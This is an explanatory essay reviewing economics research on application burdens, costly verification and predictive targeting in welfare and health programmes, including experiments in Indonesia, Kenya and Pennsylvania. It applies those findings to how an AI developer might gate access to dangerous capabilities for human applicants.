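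AI writing tools make it easier for applicants to adapt to screening by exaggerating in what they write. In Qian and Yu's model, written applications lose their value when people's skill at exaggerating becomes more unequal, but not necessarily when everyone improves equally. Suppose two applicants have the same record, but one is better by two points on some hidden quality, and each can exaggerate by a random amount. If everyone can add between 1 and 2 points, the better applicant always comes out ahead, and the same is true if AI lets everyone add between 10 and 11. But if the amounts are spread evenly between 1 and 11 points, the better applicant comes out ahead only 68% of the time.

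This example leaves out the costs of exaggerating, which Qian and Yu include, but shows the same pattern. They cite mixed evidence on actual hiring. Employers have come to value customised applications less, and the link between tailored cover letters and being hired has weakened. But software that only corrected applicants' writing led to more hiring, because it made their CVs clearer.

Requiring a written case from everyone can waste effort even if it doesn't make selection worse. Qian and Yu show that an employer who ignores the burden on applicants may choose almost the same people as it would from their records alone, while applicants put so much effort into exaggerating that it nearly offsets the value of the job to them. This supports their proposal to make the written route optional. The route sets a bar so high that weak candidates don't find it worth reaching, even if they are very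 good at exaggerating. As differences in that skill grow, fewer good candidates can clear the bar, so the route fills a smaller share of places.

A developer would have to know roughly how much the most skilled applicants can exaggerate, and keep raising the threshold for access as AI tools improve. It could instead build its predictor on traits that are expensive to fake, which would sort applicants partly through the cost gap described earlier.

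### When wider access is worth more than better prediction

Improving a predictor costs money that a programme could spend on serving more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares these two uses of money with a prediction-access ratio, the gain from slightly wider access divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. In the main model, a government can help a fraction *α* of the population and picks the people it expects to benefit most. If benefits follow a bell curve and the predictor explains a share *γ*² of the variation in benefit between people, the ratio is approximately *γ* ÷ *α*.

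Suppose a tutoring programme has room for 1% of pupils and its predictor explains 1% of the variation in how much they benefit. Then *γ* is 0.1, *α* is 0.01 and the ratio *γ*/*α* is 10, so the programme should expand unless expansion costs more than ten times as much as an equal improvement in prediction. Most pupils benefit from tutoring, so teaching two of them is usually better than searching for the one who would benefit most.

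Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, found a similar pattern for programmes that try to find the neediest people, such as job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Improving the predictor helps most when it explains either almost nothing or almost everything. In between, where most existing systems are, examining more people usually helps more. Data on hundreds of thousands of German job seekers supported this.

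These results transfer poorly to dangerous capabilities because they assume that extra recipients do no harm. Perdomo limits the analysis to goods that benefit a large part of the population, and notes that when an intervention can hurt people, prediction is also valuable for ruling them out. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues likewise assume that selecting someone who is not in need does no harm.

Suppose access is worth $500 to each legitimate applicant in the example, and each malicious applicant would do $1 million of damage. Admitting all 100,000 people creates about $50 million of value and $50 million of damage, for a net gain of about zero. Refusing everyone the predictor flags leaves $47.5 million of value and $5 million of damage, a net gain of $42.5 million. Admitting the flagged people as well would add $2.5 million of value and $45 million of damage, even though more than 99% of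 them are legitimate.

The second framework fits an access gate better if staff time for checking applicants, rather than access, is the scarce resource. The developer would then be looking for the malicious 0.05% of applicants, and could either improve its predictor or check more people. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' general results cover cases where the target group is at least 15% of the population or where the programme checks no more people than the target group contains. A developer who checks 5% of applicants to find 0.05% fits neither case.

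Later work also makes weaker general claims. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) concludes from cash transfers in Ethiopia and employment services in Germany that the best investment depends on a programme's current design, data and costs. The paper provides software that estimates the best investment from a programme's own records. An AI developer could not easily make the same estimate, because it would need to know which of its applicants were malicious.

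### Which applicants to check

Prediction and direct checking can also work together. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that even a perfectly calibrated score leaves individual cases uncertain. If a score correctly gives a group of households a 60% chance of being poor, 40% of them are not poor, and only a visit can show which. The programme in the paper's model can help a fixed share of the population and can check a smaller share first.

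They prove that the programme should give the benefit to the people with the highest scores without checking them, check the people just below them, and turn away the rest without checking. Checking somebody who is 95% likely to qualify rarely changes the decision, and checking somebody who is 2% likely to qualify rarely finds a person to help. The cutoff the programme would use if it checked nobody always falls inside the group it should check.

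If the budget is large enough, people need no check when their predicted probability of qualifying is at least one minus the ratio of the check's cost to the benefit's cost. With a $20 check and a $100 benefit, anyone who is at least 80% likely to qualify should get the benefit directly. If a check costs as much as the benefit, it is not worth checking anyone.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on records of landmine clearance in Colombia, where the benefit is a visit from a clearance team. With their best predictor, checking the right areas first raised the share of teams sent to places that had mines from 39% to 70%. For identifying Americans on low incomes, accuracy rose from 65% to 80%. Checking at random with a simpler predictor raised the landmine share only from 35% to 39% and the income accuracy only from 60% to 65%.

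For an access gate, this implies admitting the applicants who look safest without further checks and concentrating on borderline ones. But Cortes-Gomez and colleagues count only how many of the right people get the benefit, so the borderline range has to be recalculated when the wrong people do damage. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is malicious, *v* the value of access to a legitimate user, *H* the damage a malicious one would do, and *c* the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The expected value of each choice is:

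- Admit unchecked: (1 − *p*) × *v* − *p* × *H*
- Check, then admit if legitimate: (1 − *p*) × *v* − *c*
- Refuse unchecked: 0

Checking an applicant is better than admitting them unchecked if *p* is above *c* ÷ *H*, and better than refusing them if *p* is below 1 − *c* ÷ *v*. If a check costs $100 and the other figures are as before, the developer should check anyone whose probability of being malicious is between 0.01% and 80%. The flagged applicants in the example have a probability of 0.9%, which is well within this range. Unflagged applicants have a probability of 0.005%, so the developer should admit them unchecked.

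| Rule | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Cost of checks | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 99,950 | 50 | $0 | about $0 |
| Refuse everyone flagged | 94,952 | 5 | $0 | $42.5 million |
| Check everyone flagged | 99,950 | 5 | $0.5 million | $44.5 million |
| Check everyone | 99,950 | 0 | $10 million | $40 million |

A 0.9% chance of malice counts as borderline here because the damage from one malicious user equals the benefit to 2,000 legitimate users. If each malicious user did $10 million in damage, the lower end of the borderline range would fall to 0.001%, and the developer should check everyone. Misuse of some biological capabilities could be this damaging.

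Checking flagged applicants is better than refusing them only if the checks are very accurate. In the table, the advantage is $2 million, which equals the damage done by two malicious users, so the checks have to catch at least 43 of the 45 malicious people flagged. An identity check would probably miss too many, since a malicious applicant can have a genuine passport. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues leave imperfect checks to future work.

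Checks can also discourage people from lying. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how to award one prize, such as a research grant, when each applicant knows their own value to the funder and the funder can verify it only at a cost. The best rule names a favoured applicant in advance and sets a threshold. If no other applicant's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, passes the threshold, the favoured applicant wins unchecked. Otherwise the funder checks whoever has the highest claimed value net of that cost, and awards them the grant if the claim is true.

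In this model, the favoured applicant should be expensive to check, likely to be a good choice and fairly predictable. An AI developer might treat a long-standing partner this way. However, a disappointing grant winner is still worth something to the funder, whereas a malicious user does damage. The high cost of checking someone is therefore a poor reason to trust them with a dangerous capability.

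Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2023), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, describe a situation closer to an access gate. A decision-maker with a free but imperfect signal about a single applicant must accept or refuse them. The applicant wants to be accepted whether or not that is worthwhile for the decision-maker. The best rule accepts applicants with a good enough signal and refuses the others unless they appeal. Every appeal is checked, and the applicant is accepted if the check shows that accepting them is worthwhile.

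In the example, the developer would refuse the 5,043 flagged applicants by default and let them appeal for a review. If the review always worked, the 45 malicious applicants would have no reason to appeal. The developer would then review only legitimate applicants and never catch anyone, but if it stopped checking appeals, the malicious applicants would start to file them. A low number of fraudulent appeals is therefore weak evidence that reviews are unnecessary.

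Reviewers can save effort by checking only the claims that affect the decision. Albin Erlanson and Andreas Kleiner recommend this in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) for regulators weighing evidence from several parties. Likewise, if proof of employment at a hospital is enough for access, reviewers don't need to confirm the applicant's publications.

Checks can also come after access, but then they rely on penalties. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a prize whose winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold and some of those who admit to being below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Giving honest but weaker applicants a chance makes lying less attractive.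 A developer cannot safely copy this if the weaker applicants are dangerous, and closing an account is a small penalty for someone who has already carried out an attack.

Kattwinkel and Knoepfle also found that the decision-maker loses nothing by showing applicants the signal. In their example of a criminal court, a judge gains nothing by hiding the results of the pretrial investigation from the defendant. But their model takes the signal as fixed, and applicants to an access gate may be able to change theirs. A developer could therefore tell refused applicants that they were flagged and may appeal, but keep secret the easily faked traits that its score uses.

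## Randomised experiments on applications, assistance and asset tests

Economists have tested these predictions by randomly varying how people get into welfare and health programmes. The closest to a direct comparison of self-selection and predictive screening was in Indonesia in 2011, as the government extended a cash programme called PKH to new areas. PKH paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. Working with the government, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned 400 villages to one of two ways of choosing recipients. *Self-Targeting* (2014) reports the results, and its final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016.

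### Applying versus automatic screening

All 400 villages used the same proxy means test, which predicted each family's consumption from its answers to about 30 questions. PKH aimed to reach roughly the poorest 5% of families, but the formula explained only about half the variation in consumption. Even the poorest families rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, and some families with more than twice the target income still had a 5% to 10% chance.

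In 200 villages, the government followed its usual procedure. Officials took a list of households from an old survey, added others that seemed poor to them or to village leaders, tested these households at home and automatically enrolled everyone who passed.

In the other 200 villages, families had to apply. Facilitators held neighbourhood meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor, and gave examples of the questions. Interested families travelled to a registration site, queued and took the test there. Officials then repeated the test at the homes of most of those who passed.

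The two procedures tested similar shares of the population, so they differed mainly in who took the test. Alatas and colleagues had surveyed about 4,000 households before anyone in the villages had heard of the programme, so they could measure both kinds of error.

| | Automatic screening | Application required |
|---|---|---|
| Households that took the test | 35% | 38% |
| Poorest 5% who received the benefit | 7% | 16% |
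| Better-off half who received the benefit | 2.5% | 1% |
| Recipients outside the target group (estimate) | 86% | 80% |
| Average cost to each household tested | $0.10 | $1.40 |

About 61% of families near the bottom of the consumption range applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. As a result, recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less than recipients in the other villages. That figure comes from only 159 recipients, and it shrinks to a statistically uncertain 11% when the comparison is limited to villages in the same area. A larger sample of 904 recipients gives a firmer estimate of 18% to 19%.

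The evidence on each error rate is weaker. The differences in the second and third rows of the table are statistically significant, but most results were not when the economists ran separate regressions on wrongful exclusion and wrongful admission. Both procedures also made many mistakes. Even where families could apply, 84% of the poorest got nothing. *South Asia's unprotected poor*, a systematic review, found that such failures are common and that targeting by region, self-selection and existing data all did badly at reaching the intended people.

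Requiring applications was still the better use of money. Alatas and colleagues estimated how much each procedure would reduce the poverty gap, which measures how far households fall below the poverty line. For the same government budget, the application procedure would reduce it by 29% to 41% more. This estimate subtracts the time and travel costs of everyone who applied, including those who failed the test.

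Officials never visited most households under the usual procedure, so it was not a pure test of prediction. Alatas and colleagues therefore also simulated testing every household, using their own survey data with random errors added to match the quality of the government's data. Recipients in the application villages were still poorer than those selected by the simulated test, and far fewer better-off families got through. But the application procedure also missed more of the poorest families, although this difference was only weakly significant.

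Self-selection could improve on a universal test because families knew things about themselves that the formula did not capture. Two families might have the same type of roof and no motorbike, but one might earn much more. Among families with similar assets, those who consumed more were less likely to apply. An access gate could benefit in the same way if something gave malicious applicants who look respectable on paper a reason not to apply.

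### Why a small cost helped and a longer journey did not

The experiment also varied how far people had to travel to apply. The registration site was about 0.3 kilometres away on average in half of the application villages and about 1.8 kilometres away in the other half. Where the site was further away, 53% of families below the poverty line applied instead of 59%, and 34% of other families applied instead of 39%. The longer journey reduced applications from both groups by almost the same proportion, so it didn't make the pool of applicants noticeably poorer. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect on who applied.

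A rough calculation shows why requiring an application sorted people better than making them travel farther to apply. At the 22% interest rate that Alatas and colleagues used, six yearly payments of $130, starting a year later, are worth about $410 on the day of the application. A family with a 30% chance of passing can expect $123 from applying, while a family with a 1% chance can expect $4. Applying took an average of about $1.70 worth of time and travel, and they estimated that families behaved as if it also involved about $8 worth of bother. The total is about $10, so only the first family applies. Another dollar's worth of walking changes neither decision. It only deters families who were already close to not applying, including some poor families who find applying unusually troublesome.

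The sorting therefore came mostly from the test that followed the application. In the main simulation by Alatas and colleagues, which used the more distant site and realistic beliefs about the chance of passing, poor families were about twice as likely to apply as others. When the simulation assumed that all families thought they had the same chance of passing, poor families were no more likely to apply than others. The classic argument for ordeals is different: better-off people stay away because their time is worth more.

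Much longer waits would not have helped either. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before they sorted people noticeably better. In the later version, making waits six times as long at the distant sites left the poverty gap essentially unchanged and raised applicants' costs by 171%.

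People also found ways around the ordeals. During a pilot with long queues, villagers gave each other appointment times so nobody had to queue all day. In some villages in the main experiment, both spouses had to attend, but anyone who could not bring a spouse could easily get a letter of exemption.

Families' partial ignorance of the formula also improved targeting. Alatas and colleagues estimated that about half of families understood which parts of their circumstances the test could detect, while the rest knew only that poorer people were more likely to pass. If everyone had understood, recipients' average consumption would have been about 5% higher, because more well-off families with few visible assets would have applied. This is another reason for an AI developer to keep its scoring partly secret, though it should still say what kind of user each tier is for.

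These results suggest that a modest ordeal works best when a good check follows it, but the check has to be much better when applicants have more to gain. The malicious users in the earlier example valued access at $5,000. If a check caught 90% of them, applying would still be worth $500 on average, so a $100 ordeal would not deter them unless the check caught more than 98%. With a 90% detection rate, adding a penalty equivalent to about $450 for anyone caught would also deter them.

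A family that failed the asset test in Indonesia lost only the time and money it spent applying. A malicious applicant who uses a stolen identity may lose no more than that, and can try again with another. Verifying identities could therefore make a small application burden more effective.

### Ranking by neighbours

An AI developer could also ask other professionals to vouch for an applicant. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested a similar idea in an earlier Indonesian experiment. It compared three ways of choosing which households in 640 neighbourhoods would receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The programme could pay about 30% of households.

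In 209 neighbourhoods, officials surveyed every household and used a proxy means test with 49 indicators. In 214, residents met to rank each other from richest to poorest. A facilitator showed them two households' names on cards, asked which household was better off, and pinned the cards in that order on a string. They then placed the remaining households one by one, which took about an hour and 40 minutes on average. In the other 217 neighbourhoods, residents ranked the households and officials gave the test only to those ranked lowest.

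Judged by what households consumed, the proxy means test misclassified about 30% of them, compared with about 33% for each of the other methods. Across all three methods, 53% of poor households missed out and 20% of non-poor households received money. These rates are not comparable with those for PKH, which tried to find a much smaller group. Neighbours did at least as well as the test at finding the very poorest households. Their method cost $110 per neighbourhood, including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the test.

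Alatas and colleagues looked for favouritism and found none. They randomly limited half the meetings to at most seven local leaders chosen by the neighbourhood head, and these meetings led to no more errors than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money when the community decided than when the formula was used, regardless of their actual income.

Tiredness did affect residents' accuracy. The facilitators presented households in random order, so the economists could compare the start of a meeting with the end. Residents did better than the formula on the first households but got worse as the evening went on.

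The remaining difference arose mainly because neighbours had a different idea of poverty. For example, they considered widows poorer than their consumption suggested, and they took into account how much a household could earn. Their rankings still contained information about consumption that the formula missed. People also preferred the results, and neighbourhoods that ranked their own members produced 60% fewer complaints than those with the test.

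The most encouraging result for gating access to dangerous capabilities is that people who know an applicant can add information missing from records. A few respected security researchers might be enough to provide it, since the small meetings did as well as the large ones. It may be best to ask each researcher about only a few applicants, given the effect of tiredness.

But peers may apply their own criteria, as the villagers did, instead of judging the risk that concerns the developer. A researcher might vouch for a colleague because the colleague is talented or good company, and neither quality is much evidence about the risk of misuse. Neighbours can see signs of poverty every day, but someone planning a crime will try to hide it from colleagues. Peers are probably better at confirming that an applicant does the job they claim to do.

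The absence of favouritism may not carry over either. The payment was small, and the number of recipients in each neighbourhood was fixed in advance, so residents who moved a friend towards the poor end of the string risked displacing someone else, which gave others in the room a reason to object. A researcher who vouches for a friend takes nothing from other applicants, and access could be worth thousands of dollars to the friend. To discourage some of this favouritism, the developer could suspend people who vouch for someone who later misuses the model.

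Vouching also does little for people whose peers don't know them. At one of the Indonesian meetings, residents could not rank 19 of the 67 households because those households were boarders, and the facilitator had to visit them afterwards. Self-taught researchers and people who work under pseudonyms could also lack peers who know them well enough to vouch for them. A gate that accepts a peer's word should therefore offer another route.

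In the experiment, combining the two methods cost $213 per neighbourhood, more than either method alone, and was no more accurate than using the neighbours' ranking alone. One likely reason is that officials tested only the households near the bottom of the ranking, so they could remove people whom the neighbours had wrongly put there but could not find poor people whom the neighbours had overlooked. A developer that reviews only applicants with a recommendation would likewise miss suitable applicants whom nobody had recommended.

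### Vouchers for water treatment

A small burden can also separate people who will use something from those who would accept it but not use it. *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism* (Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) studied this in western Kenya with chlorine solution, which makes drinking water safer but has a taste many people dislike. The experiment involved 1,118 parents of young children at four clinics, according to *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

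The researchers randomly divided the parents into three groups. The first could buy chlorine at half price. The second received 12 vouchers, each good for a free bottle at a shop or clinic during a particular month. The third received a large free bottle immediately and another at home a few months later. Three to five months after the clinic visit, the researchers tested the water in the parents' homes.

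Charging even half price excluded many people who would have used the chlorine. About 52% of the half-price group bought a bottle, but only 12% had chlorine in their water at the follow-up, compared with 34% of those who received it free. Parents redeemed only 40% of the vouchers, yet the share of households with chlorine in their water was just one percentage point lower than with free delivery. J-PAL reports that the vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted free chlorine without using it.

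Wealthier households were more likely to buy the chlorine, while poorer ones were more likely to redeem vouchers. Similarly, a developer that wants to reach volunteer maintainers might do better with a free tier that takes a little effort to join than with an expensive subscription.

Vouchers can also sort people better than a professional's judgement. *Expanding Access to Clean Water for the Rural Poor* (Dupas, Nhlema and colleagues, 2021) reports an 18-month trial in Malawi that compared monthly vouchers with having community health workers hand out free chlorine on their regular visits. Only about 40% of households used free chlorine, and the vouchers reached those households more accurately than the health workers did. The voucher programme was also much more cost-effective.

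This kind of sorting is useful when the main problem is waste. An AI developer could require monthly renewal and close approved accounts that nobody needs any more, which would leave fewer accounts for thieves to take over. This requirement would do little against determined attackers, who would renew every month.

### Food assistance in Pennsylvania

The experiments in Indonesia and Kenya tested the effect of requiring people to make an effort, while one in Pennsylvania made a programme that was already hard to join easier to join. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied 31,888 people aged 60 or over who were not enrolled in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but were probably eligible because they received Medicaid.

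They randomly assigned these people to three equal groups. The first group received no letter. The second received a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving a number to call. The third received almost the same letter, but the number was for a charity whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped collect the documents. Staff spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each person who went on to apply.

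| | No letter | Information | Information and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Enrollees on the $16 minimum benefit | 19% | 31% | 37% |
| Approximate cost per extra enrollee | n/a | $20 | $60 |

About 30% of people called in both groups that received letters, so the help had its effect after the call. About 45% of callers enrolled with help, compared with 23% without it. The state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, which suggests that help mainly increased the number of applications rather than their chance of success. Leaving out a reminder postcard reduced enrolment in the information-only group from 11% to 9%.

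The extra enrollees were less needy than people who enrolled unprompted. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and the extra enrollees in each group received an average of roughly $80 a month, a little over half of what unprompted enrollees received. The averages in the table are different because they include people who would have enrolled anyway. People who enrolled after getting a letter were also healthier on average, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language.

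This only partly supports the idea that burdensome applications reserve benefits for those who need them most, because about 70% of people never called, and they were needier than the callers. In the year before the experiment, their medical care had cost an average of $13,656 each, compared with $7,316 for callers, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo predicted that they would have qualified for larger benefits. The original barriers were keeping out both fairly comfortable people who had little to gain and very needy people whom a letter did not reach.

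The needier group's absence is hard to explain as a sensible decision. Applying took about five hours, which Finkelstein and Notowidigdo valued at about $75. A person who qualified for more than the minimum could expect about $4,800 over three years, after allowing for a one-in-four chance of rejection. If the time were the only deterrent, not applying would make sense only for someone who thought the chance of success was below 2%. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo concluded that people probably underestimated what they would get, and that the neediest underestimated it most. A strong dislike of claiming benefits could also keep people away, but it would have to feel as bad as losing about $4,700.

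Legitimate users of an access gate could make the same mistake. A maintainer who has read about other people's refusals may assume that applying is hopeless, and the developer would see that few maintainers apply but not why. The experiment suggests that writing to people who are likely to qualify would be an easy remedy. Letters to maintainers with long public records would probably bring in few malicious users, because the developer would choose the recipients. Offering help with forms to anyone who asks is riskier, since it makes applying easier for impostors too.

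### Why the barriers sorted people differently

The experiments produced different results partly because they changed different things. In Indonesia, families had learned at a meeting that they would face a test that poor people were much more likely to pass, so better-off families had good reason not to apply. In Pennsylvania, nearly everyone in the study was probably eligible, so people had much less reason to base their decision to apply on their chance of success. They differed in how much they stood to gain, whether they knew about the programme and how difficult they found the paperwork.

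The kind of effort also matters. A short walk to a registration site takes time but little understanding, and the Kenyan vouchers came with a calendar to help parents keep track. A SNAP application requires documents, an interview and some confidence with officials. Illness or poor English can make all three harder, so paperwork may exclude the people a programme is most meant to reach, even when a queue or a short walk would not.

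Each experiment also measured only the people who were close to changing their minds. The letters in Pennsylvania persuaded fairly comfortable people who opened their post and were willing to phone. Home visits might have persuaded the needier people who ignored the letters. Whether a requirement selects the right people therefore depends on what applicants believe, what other checks they face and which of them are already close to giving up.

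The same form could therefore have opposite effects at two access tiers. It might mostly deter busy volunteers from applying to a tier for ordinary defensive work, where nearly everyone qualifies. If a tier allows running exploits against live systems and each applicant's authorisation is strictly reviewed, the form might mostly deter people who know they will fail the review.

### What changes when an applicant is an adversary

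None of these experiments included people who were trying to harm others. The unwanted participants were families with slightly too much money or parents who disliked the taste of chlorine. Most had little to gain from being accepted, so they were unlikely to go as far as forging documents. Because the experiments show how ordinary people respond to trouble and uncertainty, they are good evidence about legitimate applicants but poor evidence about determined attackers.

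In Indonesia, about a third of the families who passed the test at the registration site failed a second test when officials visited them at home. Some had probably hidden assets, but others may have failed because of honest mistakes or recording errors. Even with fairly modest sums at stake, the programme could not rely on applicants' self-reports, and an attacker would also prepare for the visit.

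About 95% of Indonesian families were outside PKH's target group, so a small burden that deterred many of them from applying prevented a large number of wrongful admissions. The same burden would prevent far fewer at an access gate, where nearly all applicants are presumably legitimate.

A developer could not fill this gap by running a similar trial. At the 0.05% base rate used earlier, a trial as large as the one in Pennsylvania would include about 16 malicious people, or five or six in each of three groups, and the developer might never find out who they were. It could still measure the other kind of error, for example by inviting several thousand security professionals whose work it had already confirmed, randomly giving them different application forms, and counting how many finished each one.

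## Evidence from policy changes and administrative records

The unwanted recipients in those experiments cost their programmes no more than anyone else did. Health insurance is a closer parallel to an access gate, because a seriously ill member can cost many times as much as a healthy one, just as a few users could do great harm while most do none. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, studied one small step that Massachusetts added to enrolment in a public insurance programme. New enrolment fell by 33%, and the people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

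### An extra step in Massachusetts

The programme covered adults on low incomes who had no other insurance. Shepard and Wagner focused on people below the poverty line, for whom every plan was free. Applicants first filled in a six-page form about their income, family and other insurance. If the state approved them, it sent a letter asking them to choose from at most five plans by phone, post or online. At first, the state picked a plan for anyone who did not reply within 14 days. In mid-2009, short of money after the recession, it stopped, and people who did not reply got no insurance.

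The 33% fall was immediate, and enrolment did not fall similarly among slightly better-off people, to whom the automatic rule had not applied. Enrolment rose sharply again when the state restored the rule for three months in 2010. The number of people who actively chose a plan barely changed throughout, so hardly anyone had been ignoring the letter because they knew the state would choose for them. The extra step reduced enrolment about as much as a $470 increase in annual premiums would.

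This also let Shepard and Wagner see whom the extra step excluded, by comparing the people the state had enrolled automatically with those who had chosen a plan.

| | Chose a plan | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| Men aged 19 to 34 | 29% | 41% |
| Any chronic illness | 64% | 43% |
| Average medical cost per month | $408 | $228 |
| Average income, as a share of the poverty line | 25% | 20% |
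| Living in a highly disadvantaged area | 32% | 40% |

Shepard and Wagner concluded that the main causes of the missing replies were probably inattention and confusion about the rules. The missing replies are hard to explain as a considered decision, since everyone had already applied and Shepard and Wagner estimated that a typical year of coverage was worth $550 to $1,300 to the people who did not reply. Having too many plans to choose from does not explain them either, since 34% of people failed to reply even in areas with only one plan. Some letters probably went to the wrong address. People who had moved over from Medicaid, where they had not needed to choose a plan, were also less likely to reply.

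An access gate could lose legitimate users in the same way if the developer approves them and then asks for one more confirmation. The developer can check by counting the approved applicants who never start using their access. If there are many, removing the extra step may be better than offering a discount. Shepard and Wagner estimated that automatic enrolment covered 55% to 66% more people per extra dollar than larger subsidies, which also go to people who would have enrolled anyway.

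### When the people who drop out cost the least

In the classic argument for ordeals, the people who stay value a programme more than those who leave. Shepard and Wagner's model also includes the net cost to the government of enrolling each person, *C*. Enrolling someone is worthwhile if the social value, *V*, which includes the benefit to that person and to others, is greater than *C*.

An ordeal divides people into those who stay and those who leave. It can only improve on both admitting everyone and closing the programme if *V* − *C* is positive on average for the people who stay and negative for those who leave. The difference between the two groups is

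(average *V* of stayers − average *V* of leavers) − (average *C* of stayers − average *C* of leavers)

The classic argument considers only the first bracket, the difference in value. Suppose insuring a sick person costs $400 a month and is worth $360, while insuring a healthy person costs $200 and is worth $240. An ordeal removes the healthy person, who values insurance less, as the classic argument predicts. But insuring that person was worth $40 more than it cost, and insuring the sick person, who stays enrolled, costs $40 more than it is worth. The first bracket is $120 and the second, the difference in cost, is $200, so the result is −$80. Shepard and Wagner call this backward sorting.

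They measure the problem with what they call the adverse selection tax, which is how much cost rises on average for each extra dollar of value:

*β* = *ρ* × *σ*<sub>C</sub> ÷ *σ*<sub>V</sub>

Here *ρ* is the correlation between value and cost, and the two *σ* terms are the standard deviations of cost and value. In the example, *β* is $200 ÷ $120, or about 1.67. If *β* is 0.4, differences in cost cancel 40% of the gain from keeping the people who value the programme most. If *β* is above 1, they cancel more than the whole gain, unless the ordeal also keeps people whose costs are low for some other reason.

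A strong link between value and cost also makes admitting everyone more likely to be the best policy. If society gave 20% more weight to the benefits in the example, they would be worth $432 and $288. Both people would then be worth insuring, and any ordeal that removed one of them would do harm.

In Massachusetts, the people whom the extra step excluded valued insurance about 28% less than those who stayed, but their medical care cost 44% less. In Shepard and Wagner's main estimate, covering the excluded people therefore gave more value per dollar than covering those who stayed, which is the opposite of what an ordeal is meant to do. Enrolling everyone was best if society gave enrollees' benefits more than about 1.3 times their ordinary weight. The cost figures come from medical claims. The value figures are less certain because nobody in this group paid a premium, so Shepard and Wagner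 inferred the values from the choices of better-off people who did.

### Reading harm as the cost of a user

For an access gate, *C* is the expected harm from a user. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100,000 applicants are malicious and would each do $1 million of damage. If the $100 ordeal again deters a tenth of legitimate users, it removes about 10,000 of them and no malicious ones. Total harm stays at $50 million, but the average harm per user rises from $500 to about $556. Similarly, the average cost of new members in Massachusetts rose by about 15% after the state added the extra step.

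The comparison with insurance is weakest on the link between how much people want something and the harm or expense they cause. Illness makes people want insurance and also makes them expensive to insure, but wanting access to an AI model is not as reliably linked to doing harm with it. A thief may value access highly, but so may a bank's security team, and a bored vandal could do serious damage with a tool they would not have paid $20 for. Shepard and Wagner note that ordeals work better when the people who value something least are the most expensive to serve, as researchers have found in long-term care insurance. An access gate would fit that pattern if casual users, who value access least, did most of the damage.

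Harm from misuse is also much more concentrated than medical spending. The sickest tenth in the Massachusetts data cost 15 times as much as the healthiest tenth, but even healthy members cost something. In the access example, one user in 2,000 does all the harm, so a small change in who drops out can reverse the result. The $100 ordeal costs legitimate users about $9.5 million and would be worthwhile if it deterred ten of the 50 malicious users. A developer would struggle to notice that 40 malicious users had applied instead of 50, whereas an insurer can see the effect of an ordeal in its claims records.

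The reasons for dropping out may also differ between insurance and AI access. The extra step in Massachusetts mostly screened out people who were not paying attention. A gang that has planned an attack for months is unlikely to overlook an email from the developer, though an opportunist might. A step that screens out inattentive people could therefore be even worse at stopping determined attackers than the insurance evidence suggests.

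Some hassles are meant to limit spending directly. Many insurers require approval before paying for certain expensive drugs, and Shepard and Wagner cite research finding that these rules save more than they cost. An AI developer could similarly attach the most burdensome conditions to the most dangerous capabilities instead of to the first application.

### Closed offices and work requirements

The extra step in Massachusetts took little effort. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied a larger obstacle, the closure of local offices where Americans could get help applying for disability benefits. The government closed 125 of about 1,230 offices between 2000 and 2014, according to the lecture notes *Redistribution* (Finkelstein, 2025). Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs later.

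Office closures reduced applications in the surrounding areas by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and for those with little education. A typical postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter. If people who still applied did no worse without the office's help, about four in five of the missing applicants would have qualified, so the closures mostly kept out people the programme was meant to reach.

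In Indonesia, a longer journey had reduced applications from poor and better-off families about equally. The disability offices also helped people with their claims, so closing them did more than add travel time. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey or the loss of information. They show in their online appendix that the standard model of ordeals can also predict worse targeting, for example if applying mainly takes mental effort, which may be less of a burden for high earners.

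Office closures can also reduce participation in simpler programmes. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, found that participation in SNAP food assistance fell by 7% to 9% over two years after a local office closed, mainly in cities.

The finding about crowding is probably the most relevant one for an AI developer. A long review queue is an ordeal even if nobody intended it. A large security firm can assign someone to chase an application, while a freelance tester with a two-week contract may give up. The developer can avoid some of this by hiring enough reviewers before it gates another capability.

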